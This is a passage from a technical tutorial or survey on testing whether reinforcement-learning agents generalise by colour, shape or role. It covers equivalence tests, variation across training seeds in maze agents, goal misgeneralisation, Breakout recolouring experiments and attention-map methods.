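The same data make the agent look like a role-follower, a partial colour-follower or something in between, depending on how missed trials are counted. Counting each missed trial as half a choice for each ball treats the balls equally, but it doesn't separate a weak preference from poor play. No formula can recover what the agent would have chosen in the missed trials. If it had taken a ball in all 50, q could have been anywhere from 0.40 to 0.90.

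Calculating those limits shows whether the missing responses matter. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making*, agents failed to respond in only 0.35% of trials on average, so any way of treating those trials would give almost the same answer. When the limits are far apart, the experimenter should describe the agent's preference after the swap as unknown.

The experimenter might decide in advance not to classify the preference of any agent that misses more than, say, 10% of trials in either colouring. The results should still include these agents. Patterson and colleagues warn against dropping poor performers, because failures are part of what a training method produces. If agents that follow colour also tend to miss more balls after the swap, removing them would make role-following look more common than it is.

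### "No significant difference" and "no change"

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the true change is zero and asks whether the data would be surprising if that were so. A non-significant result means only that they would not be surprising enough. Two invented experiments show how little that can mean:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 20 | 5 |
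| Mean change, p − q | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation of the change | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| p-value of a paired t-test | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 90% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.39 |

The two experiments have the same p-value, and neither change is significant at the 5% level. But experiment 1 gives good evidence that the average change is small, while the results of experiment 2 are compatible with agents switching to the other ball in more than a third of trials.

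An equivalence test starts from the assumption that there is a change large enough to matter, rather than no change. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the smallest change that would matter, and then tests whether the data rule out a change at least that large. *Equivalence Tests* describes the usual procedure, which uses two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis is that the true change is at or below the lower limit in one test, and at or above the upper limit in the other. The experimenter can claim equivalence only after rejecting both.

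With a margin of 0.10, the calculation for experiment 1 is short:

SE = 0.10/√20 = 0.022

test against −0.10: t = (0.04 + 0.10)/0.022 = 6.3

test against +0.10: t = (0.10 − 0.04)/0.022 = 2.7

With 20 agents there are 19 degrees of freedom, and each t has to exceed 1.73 for a test at the 5% level. Both do, and the larger of the two p-values is about 0.007. A confidence interval leads to the same decision:

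0.04 ± 1.73 × 0.022 = 0.001 to 0.079

The whole interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10, so the average change is equivalent to zero within that margin. The interval is set at 90% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error rate. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that checking the interval against the margin gives the same result as running the two tests. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends reporting the interval together with the margin, so that readers can see whether the result would hold under a stricter margin.

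This interval narrowly excludes zero, so colour may well have a small average effect, but the data rule out an average change of 0.10 or more. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without measuring the entire population. The strongest conclusion available is therefore that the average change was smaller than 0.10.

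The margin has to come from outside the data. Research on back pain, for example, often uses a margin of 9 mm on a 100 mm scale, because that is roughly the change at which patients begin to feel slightly better. For a v1 agent, a change of 0.10 would mean losing ten more points in every hundred forced choices, and is about 15% of the change that agent D shows. An experimenter who considers that too much should choose a smaller margin before running the trials, since a margin chosen afterwards could make almost any result look equivalent.

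Beylier and colleagues give no margin or interval for their claim that the colour swap left their agents' preferences unchanged. For the Pong games, their section on statistical tests covers attention profiles but not choices. *Primate-like perceptual decision making* has a milder version of the problem. It concludes that different discount rates didn't bias its agents to the left or right because no group of 15 agents differed significantly from zero bias, but those tests alone don't show how large a bias the data rule out.

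An equivalence test on the mean change can also miss an individual agent that follows colour. Suppose 19 agents don't change at all and one follows colour like agent D, with a change of 0.68. The mean change is 0.034, the standard deviation is 0.15 and the 90% interval is −0.02 to 0.09, so the group passes the test.

The t-test is also unreliable for such lopsided data, because it assumes the agents' changes roughly follow a bell curve. Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as a default. It draws new groups of 20 at random from the original 20 agents, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the mean varies. Here it gives a 90% interval of 0.00 to 0.102, just outside the margin. The result therefore depends on the choice of method, which is a good reason to look at the individual agents before drawing any conclusion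 from the average.

Equivalence tests need enough agents to make the confidence interval narrow. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the margin is also 0.10, five agents pass only when their mean change is within about 0.005 of zero. Ten agents pass when it is within about 0.04, and 20 when it is within about 0.06. With few agents, the interval can also be misleadingly narrow because their results agree by chance. *CRAX* (2026), a set of reinforcement-learning benchmarks, reports two tasks where the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

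## Repeating the test on many agents: colour against shape in a maze

In a 2022 conference paper, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The line was in a random place each time, so the agent couldn't learn a fixed destination. They then replaced it with two objects that the agent had never encountered, a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The researchers left out cases in which it had to cross the red line to get to the gem. In an earlier forum post about the same project, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

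The test compared colour with shape rather than role, but the method is close to a colour swap because a frozen network chooses between objects whose colours have changed. Langosco and colleagues reported the same behaviour across several seeds. In 2023, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried to explain this behaviour, and their much larger experiment showed how much agents with the same training can differ.

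### Objects that vanished from the image

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first reran the original code and found that in many trials the agent had no red line in its input to choose. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. The largest mazes are 25 squares wide, so each of their squares ends up two or three pixels across. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time.

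We can roughly estimate how much this matters by assuming that the two objects vanish independently, that the agent goes to whichever object is visible, and that it finds one of them by chance when neither is.

| In the agent's input | Share of levels | Gem taken by an agent with no preference | Gem taken by an agent that always prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
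| Gem only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Line only | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

An agent with no preference would take the gem in 65% of trials rather than 50%. The reported 89% is well above that, so the vanishing line probably doesn't explain the whole result. But only about 40% of the levels would have tested colour against shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the original finding "relatively weak" for this reason.

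The training levels had the same fault. If the yellow line was missing from the input in half of them, the agent had to find it some other way, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned a search routine such as following the left-hand wall. The original pictures also had unintended colour differences, as the gem was a slightly different yellow from the line and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

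### A smaller maze and more agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours, with the red, green and blue channels each set to either 0 or 255. They fixed the maze at 5 by 5 squares, which kept the shapes visible after shrinking, and removed dead ends so that neither object could block the only path to the other. Touching either object ended the trial.

The smaller maze also cut the time needed to train an agent on a graphics processor from about 40 hours to about 40 minutes, so training 100 agents took about 67 processor-hours instead of some 4,000. The first agent the researchers trained chose the yellow gem over the red line, as in 2022. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed, each for 10 million steps, and tested all of them on the same 1,000 new levels.

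Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded two things for each agent. The first was competence, measured as the average number of steps before the agent touched an object. A trained agent took about 4 steps and an agent moving at random took about 96. An agent that averaged 90 could therefore hardly find its way, and its choices would be weak evidence of what it preferred. The average can mislead, since an agent that solves most levels in 4 steps but gets stuck on the rest might average 200, but they rarely saw this.

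The second was the share of trials in which the agent touched a given object first. This share needs a correction that well-built Pong trials do not, because an agent walking through a maze can step on one object on its way to the other. To estimate how often this happens, they placed an invisible object in a maze with the yellow line, and the agent stepped on it about 20% of the time. An agent that always heads for the gem should therefore touch the line first in about 20% of trials, so touching the gem first in 80% counts as a full preference.

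The same reasoning gives a way to read the figures in between. If an agent heads for the gem in a share w of trials and touches the wrong object by accident in 20%, then

share of trials ending at the gem = 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.6w

The share of trials in which an agent takes the gem runs from 20% to 80%, so a score of 80% means that the agent always heads for the gem, rather than preferring it with some exceptions. An agent that takes the gem in 65% of trials is heading for it in about 75% of them.

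This assumes that accidents are equally common whatever the other object looks like, which seems not to have been true in one experiment. Agents trained to reach a red line took it in more than 80% of trials when the alternative was a blue or green line, which suggests that they steered around the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents may have treated the blue and green lines as walls.

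Langosco and colleagues had calculated a similar baseline for their running-and-jumping game, based on how often an agent would hit the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. So those agents did not ignore the coin completely, although they usually ran past it.

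### What happened when the line changed colour

When the alternative was a red line, most of the 100 agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem. Several were just as competent but had no preference. One might conclude from this that agents in this maze choose by colour, with a few exceptions.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then gave the same agents a green line instead of the red one. Many now preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. With a blue line, some agents became much worse at finding either object. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain these results, because green and red are both the wrong colour.

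The explanation they propose starts from the fact that yellow is bright in both the red and the green channel. An agent can find a yellow line in either, and nothing in training favours one over the other. Against a black background, the choice of channel determines which test objects the agent can detect:

| Channel the agent relies on | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
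|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Detects both | Detects only the gem | Detects only the red line |
| Green | Detects only the gem | Detects both | Detects only the green line |

When the agent detects both a line and the gem, they are equally bright in the green channel, and only the line has the shape the agent learned to find. An agent that relies on green might therefore choose the gem over a red line but a green line over the gem. It may be following one rule in both tests, which is to look for something bright in the green channel, preferably a line, even though it seems to follow colour in the first test and shape in the second.

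By this account, red and green lines should have had similar effects, but agents chose the green line far more often. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the background textures, whose colours are spread unevenly over the three channels, making objects easier to pick out in some channels than in others. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, these agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both channels. The agents that preferred red were somewhat less competent in this test than those that preferred green, possibly because of the colours of the walls or of the mouse that represents the agent.

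They also checked whether the two kinds of choice are correlated. If the channel matters, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line, because a red line is invisible to them in both tests. They found this pattern in a regression across the 100 agents, where the choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often agents chose the gem over the red line (R² = 0.56, a correlation of about 0.75).

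This supports the channel account well but leaves 44% of the variation unexplained. Chance in the trials can't account for much of that, because with 1,000 levels per test the standard error of each agent's share is at most 1.6 percentage points. Some of it may come from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. Some agents also clearly behaved in ways that don't fit the channel account. For example, Agent-8894 (the number is its seed) preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned to look for lines first and green second.

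The evidence is also indirect, because it comes from comparing the agents' choices rather than examining their networks. An experimenter could test the account more directly by setting one channel of a frozen agent's input to zero and checking whether the agent can still find a yellow line. This would also change how the walls look, so the experimenter would first need to check that the agent could still get around the maze.

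### A result that the account does not explain

A red line against black appears only in the red channel, so every agent trained on it has to use that channel. In that channel, a yellow line looks exactly like the training goal, while a red gem has the wrong shape. Under the channel account, agents should therefore all choose the yellow line if they attend only to the red channel.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 such agents, which split roughly evenly between the yellow line and the red gem. The researchers say they don't know why.

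The paper's remark about walls suggests one possible explanation. A yellow line, unlike a red one, is bright in the green channel, so an agent that uses green to recognise obstacles might avoid it. This would fit the agents' apparent avoidance of green lines. It would also mean that a network can depend on a channel in which the goal never appeared, because other things appear there. But this is a guess, and it doesn't explain why Agent-1983, which trained on a red line, competently pursued a blue line when the alternative was a green one.

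Another experiment showed that agents can perform well without detecting the goal. In mazes where both objects were invisible, some agents still needed only 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement. They must have had an efficient way of searching the maze. An agent like that could look fairly capable in a choice test while finding one of the objects mostly by luck.

### One agent in 512

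In their largest run, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three colour channels, so the agents could learn the task in more ways. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and looked for agents that behaved unlike the rest.

Some of the differences fit the channel account. Two agents didn't prefer the original white line to a yellow one, as expected if they ignored the blue channel. Two others strongly preferred blue lines. Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly competent in every test.

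Other agents behaved more strangely. Agent-9510 lost much of its competence when the maze contained two white lines, although it had learned to find such lines. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent.

A search through 512 agents and 11 tests will always turn up something that looks odd. One agent seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but its choices were all between 45% and 50%, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this cycle to chance. Agent-439's preference is too strong to be explained by a standard error of 1.6 points. It is less certain how rare such agents are, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

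Most experiments use too few agents to detect behaviour this rare. If 1 agent in 512 behaves like Agent-439, a group of 20 has a 4% chance of including one, and a group of 100 has an 18% chance. An experimenter would need about 1,500 agents for a 95% chance.

### What this means for a colour swap

All the agents in each group had the same network design, training method and task. A colour swap on one agent would have given a clear, repeatable result, but the same test on an agent trained from a different seed might have given a different one.

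Training more agents doesn't solve the problem if they are all tested on the same pair of colours. The first 100 agents looked nearly uniform when tested with the red line, and only the test with the green line showed that they had learned to detect the goal in different ways. Langosco and colleagues could therefore be right that their result held across seeds, even if their agents relied on different cues. A colour-swap test needs several pairs of colours as well as several seeds, and ideally some of those pairs should differ in only one channel.

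The explanation based on colour channels doesn't apply to the Pong agents, because the greyscale conversion leaves them with a single channel. They can still differ in a comparable way, since one might learn to use brightness and another the opponent's paddle.

Seeds also matter in much larger networks. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six versions of a speech-recognition system built on a language model, which differed only in their training seed. On held-out recordings of the kind they had trained on, their word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On recordings from a different collection, the rates spread over 8.57 points. In a larger model with three seeds, the spread was 0.06 points on the familiar kind of recording and 2.66 on the other. None of the six runs had trained badly, and a seed's performance on familiar speech didn't predict its performance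 on unfamiliar speech. These systems transcribe speech rather than pursue objects, so the study doesn't test preferences, but like the maze agents, they agreed in training conditions and differed outside them.

### How the encoding and the training levels shape the choice

Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred the importance of colour channels from agents' choices, whereas Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) changed the input channels directly in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Goal misgeneralisation means competently pursuing a goal that the designers didn't intend. In the researchers' game, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese, which lies on a dish in most training levels. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids that mark where things are. One grid marked the cheese, and they varied how many identical grids marked the dish.

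When each object had a single grid, ordinary training usually produced agents that went to the cheese, even when few training levels had separated it from the dish. Adding more grids for the dish made agents much more likely to go to the dish instead. The mazes and rewards were the same, so the encoding must have caused the change. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between choices, though duplicate grids are an artificial way to make an object prominent.

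The study also measured what share of levels must separate the two goals before ordinary training produces the intended one. With six grids for the dish, about 1% was enough. About 10% was needed in a game where the cheese usually lay in the top left corner, and in another where agents collected keys to open chests. The 2% that largely fixed the coin game in 2021 therefore does not apply to every game.

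Rare levels that separate the two goals can fail to correct a wrong goal because they barely lower the agent's average score. If the score in each level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly averages at most α below the best possible score, where α is the share of levels that separate the goals. If training only gets within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Longer training makes ε smaller, and it helped a little. With the dish, agents that met separating levels 0.1% of the time gradually stopped making the mistake after 200 million steps. At lower rates, even 1.5 billion steps were not enough.

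Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a remedy in which a second program picks the training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that heads for the corner does badly whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the program keeps selecting those levels. In the corner game, this prevented the mistake when only 1% of the available levels had the cheese outside the corner. It worked less well in the game with keys and chests, where one version of the program estimated the best possible score wrongly and did worse than ordinary training. The program can also select only from existing levels, so for v1 someone would have to add recoloured games first.

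Those added levels need not cover every possibility. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the coin experiment but let the coin appear anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training. The agent then went for the coin wherever it was. But when Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the corner of a maze, the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. The variety needed seems to depend on the game, so an experimenter who trains with varied colours still has to test the agent afterwards.

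### Predicting what an agent will prefer

Brown and Young asked in 2026 whether one can predict an agent's choices from its training alone. They trained 298 agents in mazes of 8 by 8 squares to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring. Some agents learned one goal, and others learned a second goal after the first. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 trials per pair. The objects included one colour and two shapes that no agent had learned to pursue.

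Each agent's choices outside its training were fairly consistent, even though the training reward did nothing to make them so. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the difference between two scores to predict how often the agent would choose one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

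Shape had more influence than colour on average in these mazes, the opposite of the 2022 result, but individual features varied widely. In Brown and Young's fitted model, the cross had a strength of 8.9, the ring and the plus sign 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. So an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things to diamonds. Whether agents generalise by colour or by shape may therefore be too general a question unless the colour and shape are specified.

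The background could also help explain the reversal. The walls in these mazes are black, and black objects have to stand out from the floor, so the floor must be lighter. If it is white, a red cross and a blue cross look equally dark against it in the green channel, and an agent relying on that channel would have to choose by shape. Brown and Young don't propose this explanation, and their agents also had a different network from the 2022 agents, so testing it would require an experiment with different floor colours.

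Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. Those that had learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and the new one less. For example, an agent that learned to reach a red diamond before a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

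To predict choices, Brown and Young built a small model that gives each object a value v by adding up the values of its colour and shape. The probability of reaching object A before object B is

P(A) = e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. The model imitates training by raising the values of the goal's features, faster for strong features than for weak ones. It uses 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. When the comparison covers only which of the two objects an agent reached more often, the model was right for 79% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. A version that knew only the last goal was right for 72%.

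This helps in deciding which colours and shapes to test, but it can't replace testing, because scores based on an agent's own choices predicted its other choices better than its training history did. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each training history, so they can't separate the effect of the history from that of the seed. Their averages over many histories are reasonably safe from this problem, but a surprising preference in a single agent could be another case like Agent-439.

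Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied when an agent picks up a misleading cue at all. In *Spurious Tool Use*, they trained language-model agents on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for running code. They attached an irrelevant tag to all the questions of one kind and later put it on questions of the other kind. This resembles a colour swap because the tag now appears where the behaviour associated with it doesn't help.

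Agents searched the web on 40.1% of school mathematics problems when a tag that looked like a label from a web index was added, and on 0.9% of the same problems without the tag. Their accuracy hardly changed, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so, as in Pong, someone looking only at the score would have learned almost nothing about the cue.

Tags attached to the mathematics problems in training had no comparable effect. Yang and colleagues note that the agents had become much better at factual questions during training but hardly any better at mathematics, and suggest that a cue affects an agent's behaviour only once the agent has learned the behaviour that goes with it. The tag's meaning also mattered, as tags that looked like programming code raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points when attached to factual questions. With only two kinds of task, the study can't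 rule out that something else about mathematics prevented the effect. But if Yang and colleagues are right, a colour swap early in training could find no colour-following in an agent that will depend on colour once it plays well, so the test should be run at the end of training, or at several points during it.

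## Checking the answer with recoloured games and attention maps

A forced-choice trial tests one short decision between two objects. An experimenter can check the result by recolouring objects throughout a whole game and measuring how far the score drops, or by tracing which parts of the image most influenced the network. Neither method measures preference directly, but both can reveal problems that a choice test misses.

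### Recolouring the bricks in Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against rows of coloured bricks and earns points for each brick the ball hits. Beylier and colleagues trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. Two of these, A2C and PPO, adjust the policy directly from recent play. The other two, DQN and QR-DQN, learn to predict how much reward each action will bring, and they reuse past experience stored in a replay buffer.

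After every million training steps, the researchers tested each agent for ten episodes in the ordinary game and ten in a recoloured one. They measured the relative change in its average score r:

Δr = (r_recoloured − r_original)/r_original

A Breakout score can't fall below zero, so a Δr of −1 means complete failure and 0 means no change. An agent whose average score fell from 400 to 20 would have a Δr of −0.95.

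Recolouring the bricks brought DQN and QR-DQN agents close to −1, while A2C and PPO agents stayed near 0. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any of the algorithms, so the size of the image change alone does not explain the collapse. Ordinary scores did not predict it either, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO agents all scored about 400.

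Beylier and colleagues suspected that the replay buffer was the cause, because reusing old experience could amplify rare events that occur with particular patterns of bricks. They trained DQN and QR-DQN agents with buffers that held between 100 and 1,000,000 past steps, with three agents for each size. With larger buffers, the bricks' share of the network's measured attention rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small buffers also handled recoloured bricks better, while scoring about the same in the ordinary game. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so the buffer is probably only part of the explanation.

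Varying the buffer size gives better evidence than comparing the four algorithms, because the algorithms also differed in settings such as the learning rate. It still doesn't prove that attention to the bricks caused the fragility, because a large buffer might cause both independently.

A similar test gave a different result. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) painted all the bricks red, and the average score of ready-made DQN agents rose from 177 to 277. Making the paddle and ball slightly redder cut the average to 14. The results for bricks may disagree because Breakout already has a row of red bricks, so an all-red wall may contain no brightness the agents had not seen. The DQN agents also came from different training runs, and three seeds is a small sample.

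The formula for Δr also needs care in other games. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and an agent that drops from −10 to −20 would get a Δr of +1, which looks like a large improvement. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by measuring scores from the lowest possible one:

retained performance = (r_changed − r_min)/(r_original − r_min)

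For the same Pong agent this gives (−20 + 21)/(−10 + 21) = 0.09, so it has kept 9% of its performance.

### What scores and choices each leave out

Suppose a frozen v1 agent normally wins 21–5 but loses 4–21 after the balls exchange colours. The score can't show whether it is chasing the white B2 or missing both balls because it can't track them in their new colours. Counting hits on each ball would help tell these apart, since an agent that follows colour should still hit B2 often.

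A steady score doesn't prove that the agent follows roles either. An agent can often return both balls in ordinary play, so one that follows colour could lose only a few points there but still reverse its choice in nearly every forced trial.

A choice test has the opposite weakness, because it changes only the colours of two objects, and only for a few dozen frames. An agent that takes B1 under both colourings might still fail if the background became lighter or the paddles changed colour. In Breakout, the agents' weak point was the bricks, which a choice test between two balls would not have revealed.

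The choice of new colours matters in whole games too. Blüml and colleagues tested PPO agents with three new palettes on River Raid, a game in which the player flies a jet along a river. The average score fell from 7,849 to 393 with one palette and 453 with another, but only to 5,759 with the third. Testing only the third palette would have made the agents seem fairly robust.

Running both tests on a v1 agent narrows down the explanation:

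| Forced choice after the swap | Full-game score holds up | Full-game score collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Still takes B1 | The agent can recognise B1 by another cue and play well | It recognises B1, but the new colours disrupt some other part of play |
| Switches to B2 | It follows colour but usually has time to return both balls | Chasing B2 probably explains much of the loss |
| Often takes neither ball | The short trials may contain unfamiliar situations | The agent probably can't track the recoloured balls |

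### How to compute an attention profile

An attention map, also known as a saliency map, estimates how much each pixel influenced a network's output. The Pong agents have no separate mechanism for directing attention. Beylier and colleagues mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output, dividing it among the units that produced it one layer at a time.

If a unit j has relevance R_j, each unit i in the layer below receives a share in proportion to its contribution c_ij:

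R_i = Σ_j (c_ij / Σ_k c_kj) R_j

For most layers of the Pong network, a lower unit's contribution is its activity multiplied by the weight of its connection, and negative contributions are set to zero. If a unit with relevance 1 receives contributions of 6, 2 and −3, the first input gets 6/8 = 0.75 of the relevance, the second gets 0.25 and the third gets nothing. Units pass on all the relevance they receive, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

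The last step, from the first layer of filters to the pixels, uses squared weights instead, so pixel values don't enter it directly. Brightness can still affect the result because it changes how strongly the filters respond.

To turn these maps into an attention profile, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They feed the frozen network an input of four frames and trace the output's relevance back to the 512 units of the last hidden layer.
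2. They keep the smallest group of units that accounts for at least 90% of the relevance.
3. For each of these units, they start again with a relevance of 1 and trace it back to the pixels, which gives one map per unit.
4. They add up the relevance of the pixels that belong to each object.
5. They weight each unit's map by that unit's relevance to the output, add the results and average over 50 inputs.

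In symbols, the attention on an object o is

h(o) = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_k R_k(x) · R_o^(k)(x)

where N is the number of inputs x, R_k is the relevance of unit k to the output, and R_o^(k) is the relevance of the object's pixels to that unit. For one input and two units with relevances of 0.6 and 0.4, suppose B1 accounts for 0.5 of the first unit's map and 0.2 of the second's. Its attention is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38.

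All the agents received the same 50 inputs, collected from both trained and untrained agents, so differences between their profiles come from the networks rather than the scenes. The profiles leave out moments when the balls cross, because every input had to show all the objects without overlap. The actor and the critic share the hidden layer, so an object may receive attention partly because it helps the network predict future reward, even if it has little effect on the next move.

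### What the two-ball profiles show

Beylier and colleagues compared the profiles of 50 v1 agents and 50 v2 agents. They measured the distance between every pair of agents' profiles, ranked all 4,950 distances and calculated a statistic called R:

R = (average rank between games − average rank within games)/2,475

R is 1 if every v1 agent differs more from every v2 agent than any two agents from the same game differ from each other, and around 0 if the game makes no difference. Here R was 0.97, an almost complete separation. The p-value of 0.01 is the lowest the test could give, because it compared the real grouping with only 99 random ones.

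This R is not a correlation. It also doesn't measure how large the difference is, because small differences can produce an R close to 1 if agents trained on the same game are very alike. R covers the whole profile, including the paddles and displayed scores as well as the two balls. The average profiles connect the separation to the balls, since they show more attention on B1 in v1 and on B2 in v2, in line with the agents' choices.

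The balls looked the same in both games, so the different rules and rewards must have caused the difference in attention. But the profiles can't show how an agent recognises the ball it attends to. An agent that looks for white and one that looks for the ball level with the opponent's paddle could both attend mostly to B1.

The ordinary Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle are an example of this problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* describes maps of such agents that highlighted the ball and both paddles, so an observer would naturally conclude that the agents were using all the relevant objects sensibly.

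### Testing the story that a map suggests

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, argued that researchers too often treat attention maps as explanations. They collected 46 claims about reinforcement-learning agents from 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation for the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 were backed by additional or more direct experimental evidence.

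Atrey and colleagues also tested the popular explanation that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels. These agents often knock a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball can bounce around behind them, and one agent's map strongly highlighted the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues reflected the bricks from left to right, which moved the tunnel to the other side, but the highlight did not move with it in the same way. Reflecting the ball and paddle as well did not restore the highlight.

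This is good evidence against a general rule about tunnels, but weaker evidence about what the agent would do, because it comes from comparing attention maps rather than actions. The agent might have learned about tunnels on one side only, or the maps might be a poor guide to its behaviour in both scenes.

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating in advance which objects are highlighted, what the agent has supposedly learned and how it should behave as a result. For v1, the claim might be that attention falls on B1 because the agent recognises it as the ball that the opponent follows, so the agent will still choose B1 after a colour swap. A forced-choice test on the frozen network could then disprove this claim.

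Beylier and colleagues cite the 7% figure and designed their study partly in response to it. They used numerical profiles instead of inspecting a few images, compared agents trained under different conditions, followed the profiles through training and added behavioural tests. They also repeated the main analyses with three other ways of calculating attention.

Their Breakout experiment is a convincing reply because it changed the object that the maps had highlighted and included a control. The Pong evidence is less direct. The forced-choice test shows that attention and choice agree, but the reported colour swap involved newly trained agents, so it didn't test how the original agents recognised the ball.

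The other methods gave the same overall preference for B1 in v1 and B2 in v2, though less distinctly. They also placed more than 60% of their relevance on the background and gave more weight to the agent's displayed score. Beylier and colleagues suggest that these blurrier maps may assign some of the paddle's relevance to the score when the paddle is near the top of the screen. The agreement between methods is therefore better evidence for the ranking of the two balls than for each object's exact share of relevance.

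### Labels can swap along with the colours

Calculating a profile requires a label for every object's pixels. In the custom Pong games, Beylier and colleagues' code generates these labels from the colour map. If an experimenter swaps the balls' colours but leaves the labelling rule unchanged, the code will count the white B2 as B1 and the yellow B1 as B2.

Suppose an agent has 40% of its attention on B1 and 15% on B2, and these shares stay the same after the swap. With the old labels, the software will report 15% for B1 and 40% for B2, so the agent will appear to have followed the colour when its attention stayed with the role. The same error can make an agent that follows colour appear to follow the role.

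The published profiles of agents trained with exchanged colours don't appear to contain this mistake. If they did, the new v1 agents would have attended most to the ball that gave no reward, and the new v2 agents would have favoured the opposite ball from the original v2 agents. But anyone who adapts the code for a swap on frozen agents should check the labels. The pixels labelled B1 should have a grey level of 236 before the swap and 226 after. When both balls have the same colour, labels based on colour can't distinguish them.

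Taking the labels from the game's internal coordinates avoids the problem. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) provides two methods for locating objects in Atari games. One finds them in the image by their expected colours and positions, and the other reads them from the game's memory, which is about 50 times faster. Counting hits requires the same precaution if the software identifies the balls by colour.

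### Giving agents maps of objects

Another response to colour-dependence is to change what the agent receives. Blüml and colleagues trained PPO agents on several simplified inputs. "Object masks" black out the background but keep each object's brightness. "Planes" contain no brightness at all. Each type of object has its own grid, with 1 where an object of that type is and 0 elsewhere. The agents trained on the original games only, and the researchers then changed the colours or the rules:

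| Game and version | Greyscale pixels | Object masks | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, original | 96.3 | 97.1 | 99.1 |
| Boxing, fighters recoloured | −2.4 | 76.8 | 98.5 |
| Breakout, original | 290 | 324 | 380 |
| Breakout, redder paddle and ball | 52 | 171 | 374 |
| River Raid, original | 7,849 | 7,939 | 7,954 |
| River Raid, first new palette | 393 | 7,674 | 7,995 |
| River Raid, straight river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,932 |
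| Pong, original | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong, opponent stops as the ball approaches the agent | −4 | 20 | 12 |

Recolouring barely changed the scores of agents with planes because their input contained no colour. Object masks preserve brightness, and the agents that used them lost part of their score in Boxing and about half in Breakout. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, painting all the cars black lowered the mask agents' score from 33 to 22, while agents with planes stayed at 33.

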